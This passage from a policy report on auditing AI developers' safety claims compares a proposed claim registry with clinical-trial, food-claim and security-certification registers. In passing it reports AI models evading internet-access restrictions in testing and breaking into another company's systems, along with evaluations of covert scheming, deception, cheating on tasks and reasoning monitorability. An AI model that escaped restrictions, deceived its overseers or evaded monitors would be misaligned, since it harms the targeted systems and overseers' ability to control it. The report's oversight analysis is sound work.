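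Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined such policies much more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored twelve developers' safety frameworks, which describe how each company will identify and control catastrophic risks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

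Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit. More important for a registry, none committed the company not to suppress outside evaluators' findings. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had put in writing and warn that practice may differ, so the scores don't show that all twelve companies suppress findings. But because no framework promised evaluators the right to publish, an evaluator who wanted it would have had to negotiate for it.

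Another comparison looked at the same subject as the third row of the table. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. From 21 candidate indicators they chose five:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture
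- how easily a person can read the reasoning
- whether the reasoning reflects what the model actually computed
- how much harmful behaviour escapes the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

Davies and Bearman rated three companies on five indicators, marking 12 of the 15 results as partial disclosure and 3 as full. All three full marks were for the last indicator. They are encouraged that each indicator has been reported by at least one company, but for four of the five, that is true only if partial reports count.

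A full mark also means only that the company published the information. An outsider would need the raw reasoning to reproduce the scores, and all three companies got a partial mark for access to it. Davies and Bearman therefore want evaluators inside the companies to repeat the comparison. Their own comparison uses system cards and published research, so it can't include anything a company measured but didn't publish.

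### Who sets the terms

Outside evaluators may get very little time. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to assess Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, and then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

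Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator that refuses a short deadline loses early access to the model, and the company can release it anyway.

Developers also influence what evaluators examine and when they publish. In September 2026 OpenAI set out four areas that it wants outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a published safety claim was too strong,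 because customers may be relying on the claim in the meantime.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring had stricter terms. METR and Redwood sent one researcher each, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI removed anything important. CNA reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the fixes. A registry would need to record fixes reported only by the developer separately from fixes that reviewers have verified.

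### Evaluators inside the companies

That review was an early example of an embedded assessment. Charnock and colleagues describe two others. In March 2026, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities during a three-week pilot at Anthropic. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood spent six days on site investigating a July incident in which OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a software company.

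The six days were not enough for a thorough investigation. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, who said that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

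In September, after details of the attack became public, the heads of both companies promised more. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Anthropic soon announced what NPR describes as the first partnership of its kind, with the consulting firm Accenture. But Accenture already had a separate deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, and the companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest.

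OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

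Transluce's task is the closest to auditing claims, because it will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. If one of these tests misses bad behaviour, any system card claim that relies on that test becomes weaker. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to a few models, their raw reasoning and records of earlier runs.

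Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the restrictions. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A registry could therefore contain results about a released model but none about a more capable one used only inside OpenAI. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

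These terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, which is strong evidence because Transluce hopes to be invited back in 2027 and so has a reason not to complain. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

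OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to choose credible assessors, but he concludes that it doesn't keep Altman's promise.

### An audit of a single sentence

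The best recent example of how deep access can help outsiders check a claim comes from Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026. Anthropic claimed there that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This matters for safety because faster research leaves less time to develop safeguards for the next model.

METR read a private version of the same report, which expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public sentence could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

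METR also measured progress itself during an 11-week investigation. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Progress on benchmarks isn't quite the same as the speed of research, so this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's claim of "not yet by a factor of 2". But since the interval includes 2, a cautious auditor would probably mark the claim as undetermined.

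METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A registry entry that recorded only "low risk: confirmed" would omit this second, more worrying finding.

METR had reached an unwelcome verdict before. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too small a sample. Anthropic gave METR deep access again after that. This is some evidence against the idea that developers admit only friendly evaluators, but it comes from one company, and a developer that feared such reviews might never commission one.

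Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose these redactions, which it could not do in the OpenAI review, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

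The three arrangements differ enough that a single label such as "independently assessed" would mislead readers.

| Assessment | Time | What the public can learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks in summer 2026 | Nothing independently; the evaluators could not disclose them |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed | 11 weeks, published in November 2026 | That they occurred, and whether they mattered to the conclusions |
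| Transluce on OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from December 2026 | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

### Working without a fee

In Gujarat, the plants paid their auditors, and the obvious remedy was to pay auditors from a pool instead. Several leading AI evaluators already forgo fees. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Both accept free use of the models, and OpenAI will pay for the computing power Transluce needs.

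Evaluators still depend on the companies for access. In a disclosure cited by NPR, METR acknowledged that working with unreleased models and receiving free computing power give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. The piece also reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea of a payment pool.

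A pool would not remove this dependence. Unlike sampling a chimney, which anyone with the right equipment can do, examining OpenAI's internal records requires OpenAI's permission. A fund that chose and paid the evaluators would also need a way to secure their access, such as a standing contract that commits each developer to admit any evaluator the fund selects.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who know where the problems are. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

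The three deny any wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his statement: "Talking to METR was my job." Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property and called the reasons a pretext. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She said she had received access to the inbox for her work and had asked the IT department to remove that access.

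OpenAI says all three employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once. It told reporters that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three employees' recommendations on outside scrutiny. METR declined to comment, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

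The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, and the former employees have published no record of the conversations they describe. In their joint letter, they said they feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and signed METR up again six weeks later. Mother Jones notes that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed, but that alone doesn't show that the dismissals were the reason.

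Either account is a problem for auditors who interview staff. If the three did mishandle secrets, developers will want tighter control over conversations between staff and evaluators. If the three didn't, their former colleagues have good reason to keep quiet. An audit that relied on interviews should therefore state who chose the interviewees and whether a company representative was in the room.

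### New York City's missing audits

New York City already requires some companies to publish audits of AI systems. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and gender bias every year and must post a summary of the results online. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18, or just under 5%. Only 13 employers had posted the notice that tells applicants about the tool.

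The other 373 employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs qualify. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell which explanation applies.

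The posted audits also had suspiciously good results. Auditors divide the rate at which a tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but the results would look the same if employers with bad ratios had decided that the law didn't apply to them and posted nothing. Dye's model predicts such silence when some sellers have an innocent reason not to disclose.

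In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied heavily on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right place. Job applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

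In New York, nobody could say how many audits should exist because nobody had a list of the employers that used automated hiring tools. A claim registry would have an advantage because system cards are public, so its staff could list the claims in them before asking which had an audit. But if developers could decide which claims fell within the registry's scope, staff still would not know how many audits should exist.

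### Selection and its innocent causes

A missing outside check can have many causes, and current evidence is much better at ruling some out than at proving others.

The largest developers can't plausibly blame the fee for leaving a claim unaudited, because they spend far more on AI than a basic audit costs, and evaluators such as METR charge nothing. They might fairly point to a shortage of qualified evaluators or to the staff time an assessment takes. For small developers, cost remains a believable explanation.

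There is good evidence that some auditing methods don't exist yet, because researchers with no reason to excuse the companies say so. After the Hugging Face investigation, Greenblatt said that good approaches for understanding groups of AI agents working together didn't yet exist. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. A claim about how thousands of cooperating agents will behave may be unaudited because nobody knows how to audit it. A lack of methods wouldn't explain the missing check on the Codex comparison, since a competent team could re-run the simulation if OpenAI supplied the tasks and the grader.

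Secrecy is harder to assess as a reason. McCandlish's worry about helping other developers go faster is plausible, but a company with weak evidence would give the same reason. An evaluator who has seen the redacted material can say whether it changed the conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic. Secrecy is also a better reason not to publish than not to be audited. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers could publish summaries of sensitive information and show the details to trusted third parties, as companies already do in established kinds of auditing.

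It is easy to document a short deadline but harder to tell why it was set. SecureBio's disclosure establishes that it had four days, but the developer chooses the release date, so a deadline that constrains the evaluator can also be convenient for the company. Comparing deadlines across topics would help. If a developer routinely gave evaluators a month for topics where its models do well and four days for the others, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Too few evaluators have published their conditions to make that comparison yet.

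Deliberate selection is the hardest to establish, because it requires evidence that the developer suspected a claim was weak and steered evaluators away from it. None of the cases here provides that evidence, although developers have ample opportunity because they control access, much of the timing and some of the text. The cases also include findings that a purely selective developer would have suppressed, such as METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold.

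Refused access requests may be the most useful new evidence. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested from OpenAI, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions. A single refusal could have an innocent reason. But if several evaluators published such lists and the refusals clustered around the same few claims, readers would have better grounds for suspicion than a blank registry entry could give them.

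## Case studies: registers in medicine, food and computer security

Nobody has run a claim registry for AI, but other fields have long used its main parts. Clinical trial registers list studies before anyone knows the results. The European Union's register of health claims lists individual statements that food companies want to make about their products. In computer security, governments in the Common Criteria arrangement accept one another's certificates, so a vendor doesn't need a new audit in every country.

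### Registering a trial before it starts

Medicine had its own version of selective auditing. A drug company could run several trials and publish only those that favoured its drug. Within a single trial, researchers could measure a dozen outcomes and write up whichever had improved. Doctors who relied on the journals had no list of the unpublished trials and outcomes.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes several leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before it began. According to *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research*, an editorial from that month, trials that started enrolling patients after 1 July 2005 had to register by the time enrolment began. Older trials had until 13 September 2005.

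The sponsor or the researchers fill in the entry. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* lists its contents, including an identifying number, the treatment, the hypothesis, the target number of patients, the funder, and the primary and secondary outcomes. The primary outcome is the main measure the researchers will use to judge the treatment, such as deaths within five years for a heart drug. If the researchers later report blood pressure instead, anyone who looks up the entry can see the change.

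The editors also required a register to belong to a not-for-profit organisation and be free for anyone to consult. *The ICMJE and URM* reports that in 2004 only ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government site, qualified. The World Health Organization (WHO) has since connected national registers through a search platform, with a common minimum record that originally had 20 fields. *Heterogeneity of primary outcome measures used in clinical trials* adds that the editors accept a register only if anyone can enter a trial and the register has some way to check that the data are valid.

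This arrangement would suit AI safety institutes. UK AISI and CAISI could each keep a register under their own secrecy laws, and they would need to agree only on the minimum record. Buckley and colleagues propose something similar for AI, but the WHO network already exists.

The journals' rule worked without a law because researchers need publications. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, credits the rule with a substantial increase in registration. Many researchers still register late, though. *Registration quality and availability of publications for clinical trials in Germany* found that only 59% of the trials it examined had been registered before they began.

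A 2007 US law added a duty to report results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, the law and its later rules require sponsors to register a covered trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within 12 months of the primary completion date. That date is roughly when sponsors finish collecting data on the primary outcome.

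As of July 2024, ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 500,000 studies, but *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the law's requirements don't apply to most of them. The exempt studies include observational studies and phase 1 drug trials (small early tests, mainly of safety). An AI registry could also list far more claims than the law required anyone to audit.

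### Counting the missing results

Because sponsors should register a trial before it ends, outsiders can count overdue results. New York City couldn't count the missing audits of hiring tools, because nobody had a list of the employers that needed an audit. According to the US drug regulator, the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the reporting law have no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On 30 March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers associated with more than 3,000 trials.

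An overdue trial result has not necessarily been hidden. Some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet passed a quality review. TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results* describes the FDA's first formal notice of noncompliance, which went to Acceleron Pharma in 2021. The overdue results came from a trial of a cancer drug that the company had abandoned, and they had been available in a paywalled journal since 2019. Ocugen, which received a similar warning in 2022, had a more obvious reason not to report, because its dry-eye drug had missed the trial's main goals.

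*FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that Duchesnay and Addex received letters in October. Both companies posted their results after the FDA's warnings, but the FDA rarely sends such letters. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary notices since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. Although the law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million for results that are a year late, a company can expect to pay nothing on this record.

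Because the FDA does not publicly track compliance, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford keeps its own count. Its website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, ranks sponsors, shows how many days overdue each trial is, and estimates the fines the government could have imposed. Outsiders could do the same for AI claims if the registry let them download its data.

In the European Union's newer register, a completed field can be as uninformative as a blank one. Sponsors of phase II to IV drug trials must post a scientific summary and a lay summary within 12 months of the trial's end, or within six months for trials in children. Health Action International (2026) cited these deadlines in a June letter urging regulators to act on missing results. According to Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, sponsors reported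 116 of the first 234 due trials on time and 20 late, and published no substantive results for the other 98.

Bruckner's team also opened the documents and found that 47 of them left out the number of participants, data on some of the primary outcomes, or both. Sometimes the team could not tell whether any patients had taken part. According to Bruckner, sponsors could upload "literally any junk in PDF format" because regulators never checked the files. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) plans to require results in a structured format but hasn't announced a date. To avoid these problems, an AI registry should have separate fields for the score, sample size and model version, and staff should check a sample of entries.

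Another tracker, ctis.eu, gives a somewhat better figure, with sponsors posting results on time for 1,084 of 1,764 trials (61.5%). It covers many more trials than Bruckner's study. It also uses the date the sponsor submitted a summary, so it may include documents that Bruckner's team would have rejected.

In reply to Bruckner's study, the EMA promised that its quarterly reports would give the number of trials with results. The *Joint response* that the EMA and national regulators sent to the health groups also describes a planned campaign to get sponsors to post results on time. Fines are up to the 30 national regulators. Bruckner's team intends to send each one a list of its overdue trials and ask how it plans to enforce the law. An international AI registry would have the same difficulty with enforcement unless a particular institute were responsible for each missing audit.

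### When researchers switch outcomes

Declaring an outcome in advance is useful only if someone later compares it with the published article. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting standard, which allows researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change.

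The researchers had declared 97 primary and 818 secondary outcomes across 67 trials. They correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were new. Of the 67 articles, 58 broke the standard. Not every switch makes a treatment look better, though. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which switching favoured statistically significant results in about half the trials where researchers could check.

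They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* did best on primary outcomes, but it rejected every letter, saying it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *The Lancet* published most of its letters, but after an average delay of 150 days, by which time many doctors had presumably read the original articles. Several of these journals had helped create the registration rule but still let researchers depart from their registered outcomes.

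An AI developer would have even less reason to publicise a mismatch between its plan and its system card. Registry staff could add the mismatch to the entry themselves as soon as they confirmed it, and the developer could reply there.

The checking seems practical. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial, and the trials had about 14 declared outcomes on average. At that rate, comparing 50 claims in a system card with the developer's earlier plans would take between 4 and 26 hours. It would probably take longer in practice, because AI developers don't describe their tests in a standard way.

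Goldacre and colleagues also changed their own plan, adding two outcomes at the end of the study, but they disclosed this in the article. A registry should make it just as easy for developers to correct a plan openly. Otherwise, a developer that found a fault in its test would have to either report a bad measurement or appear dishonest.

### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did.

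None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers had previously been freer to measure many things and report the most successful. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If they could have reported that measure as their main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%), which is close to the earlier rate.

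However, Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the decline, because their sample has no unregistered trials from the later period for comparison and many other things changed around 2000. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so they found little support for the idea that competition with effective treatments, instead of placebos, explained the decline. Improvements in ordinary heart care are harder to dismiss as an explanation, because they left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

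Of the 25 later trials, 18 first received funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov launched, so researchers probably registered many of them partway through. Registering late could still have prevented researchers from choosing an outcome after they saw the final results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols.

*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, by contrast, compared registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs and found that both were about equally likely to favour the drug, even after accounting for sample size, industry funding and whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. This may be because companies registered the trials they expected to go well. If so, a voluntary register would suffer from the selection it was supposed to expose. Together, the two studies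 make it plausible that registration limits researchers' choice of outcomes, but they don't show how large the effect is.

### What AI testing could borrow from medicine

An AI developer could register a test before running it. For the Codex simulation, OpenAI could have published its planned sample of tasks and its monitor's severity scale, and named the number of turns at severity 3 or above as its primary outcome. Readers would then have known that OpenAI hadn't chosen the threshold after seeing the results. There is no evidence that it did so, but readers can't rule it out from the published card.

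Advance registration is harder to police in AI than in medicine. A clinical trial needs patients, doctors and the approval of an ethics committee, so many people know it is under way. An AI developer can run a test overnight, change the prompts and run it again. If each version of a test had a 5% chance of producing a flattering result by luck, a developer that ran 20 independent versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one, and could then register that version as though it were new. To detect this, an auditor would need the developer's internal records of earlier runs, which OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce in its pilot.

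The deadlines would also have to be much shorter. Twelve months may be reasonable for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades, but providers had retired or restricted most of the models in Facchini's audit within a year. A safety result needs to appear when the developer releases the model, or customers may see it only after they have moved to the next version.

### Food claims, one sentence at a time

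The EU's register of nutrition and health claims is the closest precedent for listing individual claims. The underlying 2006 law prohibits health claims on food unless the European Commission has authorised them. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the scientific evidence before the Commission decides.

Each authorised claim comes with wording and conditions of use. For example, a company may state that calcium is needed for the maintenance of normal bones, but only on a food that contains enough calcium to count as a source of it. A restricted claim in an AI audit works in much the same way.

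Refused claims stay on the register too. According to EUbusiness, the register gives the reason for each refusal, and companies had six months to stop using the claims that the Commission left off its first permitted list. The Commission still publishes refusals as legal acts, such as *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/1118* (2026), which rejected a health claim in May. An AI registry could keep failed claims in the same way, so a developer couldn't repeat a rejected claim unnoticed in its next system card.

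In the first round, member states submitted about 44,000 proposed claims, which the Commission combined into about 4,600 entries. The first permitted list, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012), authorised 222 claims. The Commission rejected roughly 1,600 and put more than 2,000 claims about plants on hold. These totals don't quite match the number of entries, partly because the Commission combined some entries again when it wrote the list. Splitting and merging claims can therefore distort a count even when nobody is trying to improve their score.

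Claims on some subjects were authorised especially rarely. DairyReporter's *How functional food claims are regulated* (2025) reports that the Commission had authorised only six of the 47 fibre claims that EFSA had received. A refusal usually means that the evidence was inadequate, not that the claim was shown to be false. But these results are a reason to be wary of unaudited claims in general, because most claims did not meet the standard when experts examined a long list instead of only the ones that companies felt sure about.

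The law also requires a company that refers to a food's general health benefits to accompany the reference with a specific authorised claim. An AI registry could apply the same rule to vague phrases such as "very low alignment risk". A developer could use such a phrase only beside a specific claim about the model's behaviour, with a link to the evidence.

It can still be hard to decide what counts as a claim. DairyReporter describes a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the word "probiotic". The complainants considered it a nutrition claim, one that merely describes what the food contains. The Ombudsman upheld the EU's view that it is a health claim. An AI registry would face similar disputes. A developer may intend "aligned" or "secure" as a description of its product, but customers could take either word as a promise about safety.

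### The plant claims left on hold

In 2010 the European Commission suspended the assessment of health claims about plants and plant extracts. Food Compliance International's *The CJEU clarifies use of health claims on botanicals* (2025) explains that the main problem was a lack of studies in humans. More than 2,000 claims were waiting, and in 2012 the Commission put them on an "on-hold" list, where they remain.

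Companies could keep using many of these claims under transitional rules during the hold. In a German case about advertisements for a food supplement, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2025) confirmed that the unfinished assessment did not give companies a general right to make claims about plants. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the transitional exception covers claims that member states submitted on time in 2008 and that meet the law's general requirements.

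An old claim that nobody has assessed may therefore stay in advertisements, while a company with a new claim has to wait for a decision that may never come. An AI registry could give unaudited claims a similar advantage if it let developers label them "audit pending" indefinitely. The label might sound better to customers than "unaudited", even if no auditor had started work. A registry should limit how long a claim can remain pending and mark it as unaudited when the limit expires.

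Several features of the food register would be difficult to copy. Calcium has the same effect on bones whichever company sells it, so one decision can serve the whole industry for years. A claim about how often GPT-6 Astra deletes users' files applies only to one version of one model, under particular conditions. An AI registry could set standard wording for rates, sample sizes and margins of error, but it couldn't provide a list of approved sentences for every developer to use.

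The pace is also too slow. NutraIngredients' *Mid year regulatory round up* (2026) reports that by mid-July only one ingredient had received a positive health-claim opinion from EFSA that year. If AI developers had to wait for approval before making each claim in a system card, they would probably publish much less about safety. The food register also relies on a law that bans unauthorised claims, whereas no law yet obliges AI developers to list every safety claim they make. A voluntary AI registry could mark a claim as rejected, but it could not stop the developer from using it.

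### Security certificates that cross borders

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor normally pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product. A national body supervises the work and issues the certificate, which the other countries in the recognition arrangement accept. Some of these countries do not issue certificates themselves.

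Evaluations have seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Countries used to recognise one another's certificates up to level 4. Since a revision in 2014, they have generally been obliged to recognise them only up to level 2, though higher levels can be recognised for particular kinds of product under jointly agreed requirements. AI safety institutes could begin with similar limits. For example, CAISI might accept UK AISI's audit of a claim about deleted files but want to repeat the audit of a claim about biological weapons.

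Before an evaluation, the vendor supplies a document called a security target. It identifies the parts of the product under evaluation, the threats they should withstand, the security functions they provide, and the conditions in which customers are supposed to use them. The laboratory then evaluates the product against this document. The vendor can write its own requirements or adopt a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

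Like the claim specification in Vishwarupe and colleagues' audit method, the security target sets the scope before testing starts and lets a reader see what the auditor left out. But under the Common Criteria, the vendor has considerable control over the scope. If the vendor leaves a firewall's remote-management feature out of the security target, the certificate is no evidence that the feature is safe.

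The arrangement's public list also has the drawback of a registry that shows only audited claims. It lists certified products, usually with their security targets and certification reports. If a vendor abandons an evaluation because the laboratory found serious problems, no certificate appears, and a buyer can't distinguish that product from one that was never submitted for evaluation.

### What the Windows 2000 certificate covered

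In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a level 4 certificate, then the highest level other countries had to recognise. The security target followed a protection profile written for organisations with cooperative, well-managed users. The profile covered accidental or casual attempts to get around security and explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile, well-funded opponents. It also assumed that any other system the computer communicated with was under the same management.

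Most buyers wanted to connect their computers to the internet, where that last assumption is false. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro argued that the certificate gave reasonable confidence that Windows 2000 met its requirements, but that the requirements were inadequate. A buyer who saw only "level 4" could easily have mistaken a thorough evaluation against weak requirements for evidence of strong security. In August 2003 the Blaster worm exploited a flaw in a networking service to spread across the internet to computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP.

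The certificate was accurate, because it didn't cover that kind of attack. There is no count of the buyers who misunderstood it, so the case is better evidence that the label was misleading than that it did harm. An AI registry could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose an auditor spends months inside a company and confirms that its coding agent doesn't delete files when users give it clear instructions. The entry could truthfully show a high assurance level, but a customer would learn nothing from it about how the agent responds to instructions on a malicious web page. The registry should therefore list the excluded threats beside the assurance level, where customers will see them without opening the full report.

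The American scheme later restricted the vendor's choice by requiring products to conform to an approved protection profile. AI institutes could write similar profiles for common kinds of claim. One for coding agents might require auditors to test how the agent handles unclear instructions, malicious web pages and access to real customer data. Developers could no longer leave out the hardest conditions, and buyers could compare products more easily. But profiles take time to write, and AI models may acquire new abilities in the meantime, so auditors would need permission to add tests that the profile didn't include.

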